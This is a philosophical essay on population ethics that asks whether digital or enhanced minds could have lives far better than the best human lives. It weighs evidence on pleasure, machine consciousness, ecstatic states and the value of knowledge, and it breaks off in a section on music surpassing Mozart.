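# Population ethics and minds that could exceed human pleasure and virtue

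## What is being asked, and what must one know first?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about how to compare populations that differ in size and in how well their members live, and whether adding good lives makes the world better. Its standard examples involve human beings. Suppose instead that a fixed stock of land, energy and materials could support either a thousand human lives, about as good as human lives ever get, or some number of other minds with far greater well-being, perhaps two thousand or only two hundred. Nobody in either group exists yet, so nobody loses anything whichever group is chosen. Which outcome would be better?

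The first question is whether any mind could have a far better life than the best human lives. The best human pleasures, friendships, discoveries and acts of virtue may already be close to the most that any mind could have. Deciding this requires some knowledge of what minds could exist and a view about what makes a life good. The second question is what anyone ought to do if far better lives are possible. A person can accept that they are possible and still see no reason to create them. Some philosophers, for example, deny that creating happy people is in itself an improvement.

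### Well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" for how good a life is for the one living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value by noting that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is good, but isn't good *for* the painting. Heathwood (2020) points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that clean water generally makes people better off, but only by leading to other things that are good in themselves. A theory of well-being is an account of those other things, not of what causes them.

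The usual division into three theories comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the British philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, the best life for someone is the happiest one, so an evening of music is good for a listener exactly as far as she enjoys it. According to a desire theory, her life goes better when she gets what she wants. Suppose she strongly wants her friends not to deceive her, but they do and she never finds out. Her experience is the same as if they had been honest, so a hedonist must say she has lost nothing, while a desire theorist can say her life has gone worse. According to an objective list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge, moral goodness and the awareness of true beauty. Parfit's test case, borrowed from John Rawls, is a man who could do important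 work in applied mathematics but prefers, with full knowledge of the alternatives, to count blades of grass. If only his desires matter, counting grass may be best for him, but an objective list theorist can reply that he is missing something whatever he prefers.

A ceiling on well-being would limit different things under different theories. For a hedonist, it would limit what a mind can feel. For an objective list theorist, it would limit how much a mind can know or achieve, or how deep its friendships can go. Desire theories fit the question badly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) observes that an engineer could give a mind desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Such a mind would have everything it wanted, but it is hard to believe that its life would be magnificent. One could try giving the mind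 stronger desires than ours, but comparing their strength requires a scale that covers both it and us, and standard utility theory measures the strength of a preference only against the same agent's other preferences. For this reason, most of the argument about a ceiling concerns pleasure and the goods on objective lists.

Comparing a strange mind's life with a human's also assumes that the same things make both lives good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the most common view, but some philosophers hold that one account of well-being is right for humans and a different one for other creatures. If they are right, it is much less clear what it would mean for the strange mind's life to be better than ours, rather than good in its own way.

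### The zero level, the total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

A life can also be bad for the person living it. Someone in permanent, terrible agony has a life that is worse for her than no life at all. A life at the zero level is neither good nor bad for the person living it. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 1986) describes two kinds of life just above that level. One has ecstasies that barely make up for its agonies, and the other is painless but drab, with nothing in it but "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is piped background music). The zero level is therefore the point where the good and the bad in a life cancel out, rather than a particular feeling or lack of feeling.

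Once there is a zero level, one can add up the well-being in different lives. On the total view, an outcome is better, other things equal, if it contains a greater sum of well-being. Parfit's analogy was that two bottles, each more than half full, hold more than one full bottle. The table below applies the view to invented numbers, where 0 is the zero level and an excellent human life scores 100.

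| Population | Number of lives | Well-being of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent human lives | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Minds with far better lives | 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Lives barely worth living | 300,000 | 1 | 300,000 |

In the first two rows, the total view favours the two hundred minds over the thousand humans. A hundred such minds would tie with the humans. But the total view also ranks the muzak-and-potatoes population above both rows.

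Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. His 1984 wording, reproduced in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019), is that for any population of ten billion or more people, all with excellent lives, one can imagine a much larger population that would be better, other things equal, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Suppose *N* people live at a high welfare level *h*, and *M* people live at a level *e* just above zero. The second population has the greater total when *M* × *e* is greater than *N* × *h*, and since *M* has no limit, some *M* is always large enough. Better minds do not let the total view avoid this conclusion, because raising *h* from 100 to a million only multiplies the required *M* by ten thousand.

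Parfit did not think anyone would face this choice in practice. Much of what a person consumes only raises her life to the zero level, which adds nothing to total well-being, so spreading resources over a vast number of barely good lives produces well-being inefficiently. He did not think this defended the total view, because a principle that ranks an imagined outcome wrongly is mistaken even if nobody can bring the outcome about. People who reject the total view face difficulties too. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) say in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that it is surprisingly hard to find any theory that avoids the conclusion without implying something else very counterintuitive.

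The numbers in the table look more exact than a philosopher could defend. Parfit doubted that quality of life differs between groups by precise amounts, and said his arguments required only that some people can be worse off than others, by more or by less. The 1,000 matters most here, because if no mind could live much above the best human level, the second row describes something that could not exist.

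### Four ways of exceeding a human life

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways that digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, might get more well-being out of resources than humans do. They call a being that is superhumanly good at this a super-beneficiary, a less pejorative term for what Robert Nozick called a utility monster. Some of these ways don't affect the quality of a life, so a different grouping is more helpful for asking whether there is a ceiling on how good a life can be.

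A digital mind could experience more time than a human does in the same calendar period. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that a digital mind with roughly human abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than we do. It might then have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

A digital mind could also need less energy than a human. In one hypothetical case, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

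Or its goods could be more intense than ours. It might feel pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce, and understand a subject more deeply than any human does.

The remaining possibility is that its life contains kinds of good that no human life has. An oyster can't have the good of reading Shakespeare, however pleasant its life is, and there may be goods that are out of our reach in the same way. This possibility is the hardest to argue about because nobody can give an example.

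Speed and cheapness only multiply what humans already have. A mind that lived through ten thousand years of good human days would accumulate more well-being than any of us, without any day being better than ours. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, in a 2020 report on comparing the welfare of different animals, distinguishes welfare at a particular time from welfare over a whole life. One case is harder to classify. Human enjoyment fades through boredom and tolerance, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a designed mind might be free of both, so that it could spend all its hours at the level of our best ones. Its life as a whole would be far better than any human life has been, but no moment of it would be beyond human reach, so it belongs in the same category as the longer lives.

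Parfit thought that no amount of extra time could make up for some differences in quality. He imagined choosing between a hundred years of extremely high quality, the "Century of Ecstasy", and an endless life of muzak and potatoes, the "Drab Eternity". If each drab day has the same small value for him, the days must eventually add up to more than the finite value of the century. He still held that the century would give him the better life, and that no amount of the drab good could match it. This is an appeal to judgement, and people's judgements differ. In a similar case, the choice is between eighty human years and the faintly pleasant life of an oyster for as long as one likes. Many say that they would always choose the human life, while some accept that a long enough oyster life would be preferable. Someone in the second group will care less whether human goods are near a ceiling, since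 she thinks that enough ordinary goods can do whatever better ones could. But even for her, the best human *moments* fall short of what is possible only if there could be more intense goods or new kinds of good.

### Two pairs of terms

A mind's capacity for well-being is the highest well-being that a mind of its kind could reach in good conditions. Its moral status is how much its well-being counts. On some views, one being's pain could matter more than exactly the same pain in another being, so a mind could have a greater capacity for well-being than a human without having a higher moral status.

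The words "of its kind" in the first definition exclude what a mind could achieve only by becoming a different kind of mind. Rethink Priorities imagines genetic engineers breeding a pig whose pleasures are orders of magnitude greater than any creature has ever felt, and says this possibility would tell us nothing about the capacity of ordinary pigs. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne uses piano playing to distinguish potential from capacity. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piece after a good deal of practice, but only a few have the capacity to play one now. The engineered pig would count as a mind of a new kind. If its life as a whole could go better than any human's, it would be a superhuman mind, meaning a possible mind, digital or biological, whose capacity for well-being or virtue exceeds that of any human.

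"Perfectionism" also needs care, because Parfit uses it for the view that losing one of the best things in life, such as the best kinds of creative activity, aesthetic experience or personal relationships, can make an outcome worse even if people gain overall. The more familiar human-nature perfectionism, rooted in Aristotle and defended more recently by Thomas Hurka, is a theory of well-being on which a good life consists in developing the capacities essential to one's kind.

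### The assumption about consciousness

Shulman and Bostrom assume without argument that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it could. The main argument in favour rests on computational functionalism, the view that consciousness arises wherever the right computations occur, whatever carries them out. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) calls this view promising but highly debated, partly because it seems to imply that if a whole nation of people acted out the parts of neurons, the nation itself could feel pain.

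On the other side, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi concluded in *Nature* in 2026 that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they use "intelligence" for anything a system does. They could therefore classify any ability a machine showed as intelligence, so no experiment could ever provide evidence for machine consciousness.

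Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, raise a related objection to the idea that only living things can be conscious. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with a chip that processes information in exactly the same way, she would behave as before and still insist that she was conscious. If biology matters for its own sake, her consciousness may have changed or vanished, and no test could show it. If biology matters because it allows some kind of processing that machines cannot do, the claim is testable, but Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence for it so far. Their argument is about what science could establish, and they grant that the untestable version might be true. They also report broad agreement that *current* AI systems are not conscious, but far less agreement on why.

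If the sceptics are right that silicon cannot support conscious experience, then for a hedonist a digital mind has no well-being, whatever it does. If the minds in the second row of the table are digital, their score falls from 1,000 to zero. Most of the advantages of speed and low cost are lost too, since these come from computer hardware. A desire theorist has slightly more scope to credit digital minds with well-being, because one can attribute preferences to a system from its behaviour without settling whether it feels anything.

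Even if no computer could ever feel anything, biological minds might exceed ours, so we would still need to ask how good a mind's life could become and how the theories of population ethics would rank a world of such minds. Shulman and Bostrom allow that enhanced humans could have at least some of the goods they describe, and mention David Pearce's proposal to engineer biological minds to live on "gradients of bliss" instead of the present range from pain to pleasure. They expect this route to be more costly, at least in the nearer term. It might take brain surgery or extensive drug treatment, and a change radical enough to matter could destroy the person's identity or other parts of human nature that we value. The claims that depend on conscious machines are therefore mainly those about how many better minds there could be and how few resources each would need.

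## Could a mind feel far greater pleasure than any human?

If hedonism is true, a mind can have a better life than ours only by feeling better than we do. It might spend much more time in good states that humans already know, which Shulman and Bostrom call "hedonic skew". Or it might have a wider hedonic range (the span from the worst to the best feelings a mind can have) and reach bliss that no human brain can produce. They think the wider range is more speculative, and the arguments for it are quite different from those for skew.

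### More time in the good states

Natural selection favoured feelings that led our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those feelings made them happy. Food gives us less pleasure once we are full, and sexual pleasure depends on libido. The pleasure of high status is always scarce because only a few people can be near the top. Someone designing a mind could leave out these limits, along with boredom and tolerance.

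A mind could feel much more pleasure than a human even if its best moments were no better than ours. Suppose someone is awake for sixteen hours. One hour is wonderful, worth 8 on some scale of pleasure, and the other fifteen are mildly pleasant, worth 1 each, so her day adds up to 23. If a mind felt 8 for all sixteen hours, its day would add up to 128, more than five times as much.

A mind that always felt wonderful might have no reason to do anything. David Pearce's "gradients of bliss" offer a way around this. The mind's feelings would still rise and fall with how well things were going, while always staying good. Suppose three outcomes feel like −2, 0 and 5 to an animal. Adding 20 to each gives 18, 20 and 25, and the gaps stay the same. If the animal's behavior depends only on the gaps, it will act as before but never suffer.

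Nobody knows whether motivation works like that. If it does, it's puzzling that animals feel pain at all. Perhaps strong feelings use energy, so signals close to zero use the least. Or perhaps pain does something that a smaller pleasure cannot, such as making an animal stop what it is doing and run. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* offers several speculative explanations, but its author admits to remaining very confused.

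Satiation may also be useful. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, points out that a mind that never tired of anything might get stuck repeating one pleasure forever. A hedonist could accept this, since the mind would still have an enormous amount of pleasure. It is a bigger problem for those who think the best lives contain a balance of different goods, because a mind that never gets bored with one good has little reason to move on to another. A designer might avoid the problem by separating how good something feels from how strongly the mind wants to repeat it. But the main argument for a wider hedonic range assumes that, in animals at least, the two go together.

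### The evolutionary argument for a wider range

To many people, the worst human pains seem more intense than the best human pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary explanation, and use it to argue that better pleasures are possible. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The intensity of an animal's pleasures and pains corresponds to how strongly they drive its behaviour.
2. Natural selection tends to adjust that drive to how much is at stake for reproduction.
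3. An animal can lose a great deal of reproductive success in seconds, but can only gain it slowly. A few moments in a fire can end its chances of ever having offspring. Starving takes weeks, so no single meal matters much, and a minute of mating produces only a small fraction of a child on average.
4. Selection therefore had more use for pains that are extremely intense from second to second than for equally intense pleasures.
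5. An engineer is free of this pressure, and could build a mind whose pleasures are as intense as our worst torments.

The claim about what is at stake looks fairly safe. Magnus Vinding considers a possible counterexample in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, which defends the view that reducing suffering has priority over creating happiness. Somebody who gains great power might have far more offspring than average, and perhaps this gain is larger than what an average person loses by dying. Vinding doesn't find this wholly convincing, because having many offspring takes continual investment, while a single death ends all further reproduction.

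However, the premises about selection and reproductive stakes concern only motivation. They explain why an animal would try harder to escape a fire than to get a meal, whatever either feels like. Only the opening premise connects motivation to felt intensity, and Shulman and Bostrom state it as a condition without claiming to have established it. It could easily be false, since a smoker can badly want a cigarette that he will barely enjoy. Vinding describes a model in which cravings and needs drive us both away from danger and towards food, and a meal mostly gives us relief. The desire to escape a fire could then be stronger than the desire for a partner for reasons that don't involve positive pleasure.

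For the last step, Shulman and Bostrom also have to assume that the pleasure side of the scale can extend at least as far as the pain side. If the story is right, it explains why humans would lack extremely intense pleasures even if such pleasures were possible, so their absence from human life is not much evidence against them. But this doesn't show that they are possible. Similarly, our ancestors never needed to see a red ten times redder than a ripe tomato, but we can't infer from this whether there could be such a red.

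Suppose Shulman and Bostrom's argument is right. If the worst human torment is −100 and the best human pleasure is +20, the argument supports the possibility of a pleasure at +100, five times better than anything a human has felt. It doesn't support +1,000, because its only evidence that brains can produce feelings stronger than our best pleasures is human pain, which stops at −100. Shulman and Bostrom say only that bliss further outside human experience "might also be possible". And if the best human pleasures are already as intense as the worst pains, the argument gives no reason to expect greater ones. Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human lives, and the argument doesn't make this easier.

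### Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?

Shulman had argued for a related symmetry eight years earlier, in the blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He imagined computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he called "hedonium", and hardware that does the same for pain, which he called "dolorium". By default, he expected hedonium to produce as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain. Pleasure and pain seem to make similar demands on memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, and the evolutionary reasons for an imbalance would not apply to hardware that doesn't have to keep an animal alive.

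In the comments, Gwern disagreed, arguing that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so there is no reason to expect as many pleasant mental states as painful ones. Stimulating nerves can easily cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. If pain goes with disorder and pleasure with order, pleasure will always take more resources to produce. Shulman replied that pain goes with disorder only because evolution attached it to damage, and that nobody needs to copy this link in an artificial mind. Gwern answered that satisfying a mind that cares about the outside world and has true information about it takes as much work as putting the world in order. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Shulman's claim for minds whose pleasure doesn't depend on how the world is going.

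Knutsson (2017) accepts that someone could produce beings that feel more pleasure and pain than humans do, but he raises the more basic question of what a unit of pleasure is. We couldn't say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and he thinks pleasure and pain pose much the same problem. One possible reply is that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension, a view that *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends as "dimensionalism". That would make the comparison meaningful, but a single dimension can extend further one way than the other. Temperature, for example, can't fall below about −273°C but reaches millions of degrees at the centre of the sun.

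Knutsson also notes that efficiency differs from intensity. Suppose a given amount of energy could produce either a thousand faint pleasures worth 1 each or one intense pleasure worth 500. Hedonium would produce the faint ones, because they add up to more. So even if H and D are equal, the worst possible pain could be far more intense than the best possible pleasure. Shulman's symmetry matters a great deal for how much total pleasure a civilisation could produce, but it doesn't settle how good any single moment could feel.

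### Is there a ceiling?

Extreme feelings tend to take over a mind. Someone in agony can't think about her work, and intense pleasure can be absorbing in the same way. Perhaps a feeling reaches its maximum intensity when it has all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern, since it is hard to see what further intensity would do. If so, and if humans can already reach this point, even briefly, no mind could feel anything more intense.

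Shulman and Bostrom raise this possibility in a footnote and reply that a larger mind, one that is "more conscious", could plausibly contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience. It isn't clear that this would make anyone better off. Two minds, each as blissful as attention allows, contain twice as much bliss as one, but neither benefits from the other's existence. If an engineer joined them into a single subject, that subject might have twice as much pleasure as either mind had before. Or its experience might be larger but no more pleasant, just as joining two red screens makes a bigger screen but not a redder one.

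Ordinary experience gives some support to the first answer, since a warm bath is better with music than in silence. But the music may raise one overall level of pleasure, which could still have a maximum. The distinction matters a great deal for whether any *one* life could be better than ours, but hardly at all on the total view, which counts the same amount of bliss equally however many subjects it is spread across. Shulman and Bostrom don't settle the question in their footnote.

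The critic in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* goes further and suspects that every mind capable of pleasure has the same maximum. It is notoriously hard to say what makes one individual's pleasure more intense than another's, and the critic thinks one of the better solutions is to treat everyone's peak as equal. A commenter named Michael objected. Suppose your worst suffering is 20 times as intense as your best pleasure, while mine is 40 times as intense as my best pleasure. If our best pleasures are equal, my worst suffering is twice as bad as yours. If our worst sufferings are equal, my best pleasure is half as good as yours. Either way, one of us can feel something more intense than the other can. The critic accepted that this probably rules out the simple version of the idea.

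Michael also brought up a creature so simple that any pain it feels takes over completely. If taking over completely is what maximum intensity means, then every little injury to this creature is as bad as the worst torture of a human. That is hard to believe, although, as Michael says, we might doubt that such a creature feels anything.

Epicureans set a much lower ceiling, holding that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Vinding is sympathetic to this view. If it is correct, a perfectly undisturbed human already has the greatest possible pleasure, and a superhuman mind could only stay in that state for longer. Most people will think they have felt something better than being undisturbed. But Vinding quotes the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports several kinds of unusually intense bliss from meditation and drugs, yet denies that pleasure exists as a positive thing. One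 person's introspection can't establish this, but it shows that people who have had extreme experiences may still disagree about them.

### The top of the human range

Humans may be capable of greater pleasure than most people know. In ecstatic epilepsy, a rare condition, a seizure begins with bliss, physical well-being, great mental clarity and often a sense of unity with everything. The feeling usually lasts between a few seconds and half a minute. Picard (2023), in *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*, reports that she and a colleague had collected 52 cases from the medical literature by 2016, and that her own group has identified about 30 patients. She thinks the condition is more common than this suggests, because patients struggle to describe it and fear that doctors will think they have a psychiatric disorder.

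It's hard to know how seriously to take people's descriptions of such states, but some patients also act as if the states were extremely good. *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus* describes patients who are reluctant to take epilepsy medication because they want to keep having the experience.

Doctors can sometimes bring on the feeling with a small electric current. Before epilepsy surgery, they may put electrodes into a patient's brain to find where the seizures start, and they can use these electrodes to stimulate one spot at a time. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* describes the first success, in a 23-year-old woman. Stimulating her anterior insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, produced the same pleasant floating sensation as her seizures. Stimulating her amygdala made her anxious. Picard knows of at least six patients whose ecstatic feelings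 doctors have reproduced this way.

Stimulation can also produce ecstatic feelings in people who have never had an ecstatic seizure. *Advances in brain and religion studies* describes a 56-year-old man who felt blissful clarity after three seconds of stimulation and compared it to "looking at infinity". In June 2026, Picard, Mulatti and colleagues presented three more patients from several hospitals in *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*. They knew of only two earlier cases. One patient felt at one with the whole universe, another felt intense serenity and happiness, and the third said it was like being with her daughter in a meadow full of flowers on a sunny day. Currents of 1 to 4 milliamps were enough to produce these effects, which were reproducible in each patient.

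So a brain can apparently produce these states within seconds, even if it never has before. But the team chose the three cases afterwards because they were remarkable, and Picard says the same stimulation has no such effect in many patients.

In a larger study, stimulation rarely produced any emotion. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, reviewed 500 epilepsy patients in Beijing with about 10,000 electrode contacts between them. After excluding responses that came with seizure activity, they found happiness at 37 contacts in nine patients and fear at 35 contacts in sixteen. These counts are an imperfect test of Gwern's claim that pleasure is harder to induce than pain, because fear is not pain and surgeons place electrodes where they suspect seizures, not evenly across the brain. The study also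 didn't measure how strong the emotions were.

Meditation can produce bliss that lasts much longer. Jhana is a Buddhist practice in which a meditator passes through a series of increasingly absorbed states. In *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (2025), researchers scanned one experienced meditator moving through eight such states on five consecutive days, recording 27 runs that averaged about eight and a half minutes. Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) also studied jhana using brain scans and meditators' reports in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*. If skilled people can enter a very positive state at will and stay there for minutes, then ordinary human brains don't always shut off great pleasure quickly, which modestly supports hedonic skew.

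The later stages of jhana are harder to place on a scale of pleasure. Meditators interviewed for *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* (2024) described a feedback loop in which concentration produces joy and calm, which then make it easier to concentrate. The early phases can be rapturous, but they give way to stillness. An Epicurean could take this as a sign that the best state is an undisturbed one. The meditators could equally value stillness for reasons other than pleasure.

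There is more research on psychedelic drugs, which researchers can give to volunteers in controlled studies. Picard reports that people's attitudes to life and to themselves remained more positive for over a year after such sessions. She regards drug-induced mystical states as less "pure" than epileptic ones, because the high doses that produce them usually also cause visual distortions. The field's standard 30-item questionnaire measures how *mystical* an experience was. A high score could go with enormous pleasure, but the questionnaire doesn't measure how much pleasure someone felt.

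Picard observed that patients who remained aware of their surroundings during a seizure saw colours and outlines more vividly than usual, so great bliss doesn't have to displace other experiences. But she also thinks the bliss may come from a feeling of complete certainty. She hypothesises that the brain constantly predicts the state of the body and registers an error when it is wrong, and that the seizure stops these error signals. Errors can't fall below zero, so if she is right about the mechanism, this kind of bliss may have a maximum, and some humans may already have reached it.

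### What people's ratings can show

None of these studies establishes how much better an ecstatic state is than an ordinary good mood. Researchers who want a number usually ask people to rate their feelings from 0 to 10. Junge and Reisenzein (2016) say that most emotion researchers would probably agree that such ratings fall between an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the feelings, and an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal differences. Neither scale would let us conclude that an 8 is twice as pleasant as a 4, because that also requires a true zero.

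Ratings are even less reliable when compared between people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* gives the example of a patient with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, and a child with a skinned knee who both rate their pain at 7. Asked to compare the pain with the brightness of a strong light, the patient might stay at 7 while the child drops to 3, because the child didn't know how bad pain can get. If the same is true of pleasure, people who have never felt anything near the top of the scale may be giving 9s and 10s to pleasures far below it.

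In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) suggested that each step up a rating scale multiplies the intensity of a feeling instead of adding to it, so ratings compress an enormous range. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) give a more exact version, which holds that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest and are common enough to matter.

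An online survey from 2019 tested this idea. After 13 of the 110 responses were removed as likely bots or jokes, 97 people remained. They described their most intense and second most intense pleasures and pains, rated each on a sliding scale from 0 to 10, and then said directly how many times more intense the top one was. For pleasure, the median ratings were 9.6 and 8.5, which would make the best experience about 1.1 times as intense as the second. When asked directly, the median answer was 2 times. Among the 64 people whose answers allowed the comparison, 88% gave a bigger ratio directly than their own ratings implied.

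So people seem to run out of room at the top of a 0–10 scale. The survey also gives a small reason to doubt that feelings stop getting more intense once they take up all of a person's attention. The label at 8 on the pain scale described pain so intense that it is hard to think of anything else, yet the median rating for respondents' worst pain was 9.6.

That result falls well short of showing a hundredfold range. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that if each step is a doubling, about six steps would separate the mildest experiences from the most intense. (Six doublings give a factor of 64, so a hundredfold range would take seven.) But there is no good reason to assume that the doublings continue all the way down, because the survey asked for this ratio only between the top two experiences of a person's life, where one would expect the biggest gap. Similarly, the largest city in a country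 is often twice the size of the second largest, while the tenth and eleventh are nearly the same size.

They also ran simulations and found that a heavy-tailed distribution of experiences, in which extreme ones are fairly common, matched the answers better than a normal distribution did. But the simulations were fitted to the numbers people reported, and if people say "five times" or "ten times" when they mean "a lot", those numbers will have a heavy tail whatever their feelings were like. The researchers accept that exaggeration is a problem. To be conservative, they left out answers of a hundred times or more, even though those answers would have helped their case.

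Their other evidence has similar weaknesses. On the KIP scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is ten times as bad as a 5, and on Schmidt's index of insect stings, each number is ten times as painful as the one before. These factors of ten come from the makers' instructions for reading the scales, and are based on the judgement of people who know extreme pain well, not on independent measurement. Other researchers have found some support for treating ratings as linear, although only 56% of the participants in one pilot study said they used the scale that way. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a compromise in which ratings are roughly linear up to about 8 and heavily compressed above that. This is plausible, and it would mean that human pleasure goes higher than most surveys suggest, but it would not show that any mind could feel more pleasure than humans can.

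### What "ten times as pleasant" could mean

We could define "far greater pleasure" by counting just noticeable differences. We start with someone who feels neither pleasure nor pain, increase her pleasure very slowly, and add one to the count each time she notices a change. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy use this thought experiment to show that a wide range of feeling would be a real fact about a person, and not just a result of how finely the scale is divided. On this measure, a pleasure 500 steps above neutral would be ten times as great as one 50 steps above. But a mind could score highly just by being good at noticing small changes. Knutsson suggests that hardware built to maximise noticeable differences might seem to us like cheating, since it could reach a huge count without seeming to feel anything very intense.

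Another way is to look at what people would give up. Suppose someone rates a bland day at 2, a pleasant day at 6 and the best day she can imagine at 10. Suppose we ask her how many pleasant days she would let become bland in exchange for turning one bland day into a best day. If her ratings are accurate, she loses 4 points for each pleasant day she gives up and gains 8 from the best day, so she should give up two at most. If she would in fact give up twenty, the best day must be worth 80 points more than a bland one, or 82 in total. That makes it about fourteen times as good as a pleasant day, while her ratings made it less than twice as good.

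The answer depends on where zero is. If a bland day is neutral for her, a pleasant day is worth 4 and the best day 80, so the best day is twenty times as good rather than fourteen. The test also assumes that she cares only about how the days feel, and that twenty days matter twenty times as much as one. But she may want the best day because she would remember it for the rest of her life, or because it would be her wedding. Someone who thought about days as Parfit thought about the Century of Ecstasy might give up any number of mildly pleasant days for the best one, and then the test would produce no number.

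Even a perfect version would only compare one person's days with each other. To say that another mind's pleasure is ten times as great as any human's, we need a link between the two minds. Michael suggested starting with a digital copy of a human brain and changing it in small steps, each making its experiences more intense. If the copy could judge every step against the one before, its judgments might add up to a comparison between the human and the final mind. He wasn't sure that these judgments would be valid. A change that seemed to increase the copy's pleasure might have altered only its reports. And many minds would be too different from ours for any such series of steps to reach them.

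### The same freedom applies to suffering

An engineer who could design a mind to feel greater pleasure than humans could probably design one to feel greater suffering too. Shulman and Bostrom mention misery outside human experience alongside bliss. If a larger mind could feel a greater amount of maximal pleasure, it could also feel a greater amount of maximal agony. Tolerance dulls some human pains, and people in extreme pain can pass out, but a designed mind might have neither form of relief.

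It is also unclear whether people would mostly build minds that feel pleasure rather than pain. Knutsson points out that even if pleasure and pain cost the same to run, hardware that produces pain may be cheaper or easier to create. Vinding thinks that if the future is highly competitive, intense suffering could remain useful for driving behaviour, as it seems to have been for animals. Another commenter on Shulman's post expected the amounts of hedonium and dolorium to rise together, because anyone who wanted to fill the galaxy with pleasure would be an obvious target for rivals threatening to create pain. How much this risk should count against creating such minds depends on the moral theory. Vinding would say that no amount of pleasure, even if equally intense, could make up for the pain.

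## Could a mind surpass us in knowledge, friendship and achievement?

A limit on pleasure would limit how good a life could be only if hedonism is true. On an objective list theory, a mind no happier than we are could still have a far better life, because it might have much more of the other goods on the list. Lists vary, but the philosopher Thomas Hurka's is typical. According to *The Best Things in Life*, a review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he counts pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship as the best things. Others add aesthetic appreciation. Shulman and Bostrom think that many such goods could reach extreme levels in digital minds. But the goods might have quite different limits, so we should consider them one at a time.

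### Knowing more and understanding more

A mind with enough memory could know the number of grains of sand on every beach on Earth, but few people would envy it. In a lecture at Oxford, Hurka (2024) recalled that the value of knowing how many grains of sand there are on Coney Island beach came up in his job interview at Harvard, and that he didn't have a very good answer.

He now answers that such knowledge has a tiny amount of value, and that the number of *kinds* of truth someone knows matters more. He needs to distinguish kinds anyway, because anyone who knows a truth also knows that its denial is false, that the denial of its denial is true, and so on forever. Within a kind, each further truth adds either nothing or an amount that quickly shrinks towards zero. He imagines the number of kinds is large but finite.

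This seems to limit how much breadth of knowledge can be worth, although Hurka doesn't draw that conclusion. Suppose the first truth of some kind is worth 1, the next a half, the next a quarter, and so on. Then no amount of knowledge of that kind can be worth more than 2. If there are a million kinds, breadth could be worth at most two million, and a well-read human with nearly all the value available in ten thousand kinds would be at about 1% of the maximum. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a good can have a maximum far above the human level.

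Hurka also thinks some truths are much better to know than others. One reason is extent, meaning how much of the world a truth is about. Humans may already know truths of nearly the greatest possible extent, since many students know a law of physics that covers every object at every time and place. Hurka also thinks the value of extent must have an upper bound, because otherwise knowing a single such law would be worth far more than is plausible.

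The other reason, which he thinks may be more important, is how many other truths a person has used this one to explain. He illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. Each truth is worth one unit, plus one more for every other truth the person understands through it. Seven unconnected facts are worth 7. If one of them explains the other six, the total is 13. If one explains two, and each of those explains two more, the total is 17. He would give extra credit for precision and for explaining very different kinds of fact, as Newton did with falling bodies and planets.

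A superhuman mind would have the most room to surpass us in knowledge. Hurka once came across a pond north of Toronto that biologists were studying, and reflected that such people can deeply understand something very small. Much human expertise is like this. One person understands the pond and another understands the chemistry of stars, and neither can follow the other's papers. A single mind that understood both could find connections that nobody can see now.

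Explanations might eventually run out, at least in physics, if there is a final theory that nothing deeper explains. Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding has any distinctive value, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*. If it doesn't, the case for superhuman knowledge rests mostly on breadth, where returns diminish fastest.

### Better music than Mozart

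Nick Bostrom imagines someone celebrating her 170th birthday after a long series of enhancements. She listens to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad muzak. If such music is possible, the best human music ranks about as low as the muzak in Parfit's example of a life barely worth living.

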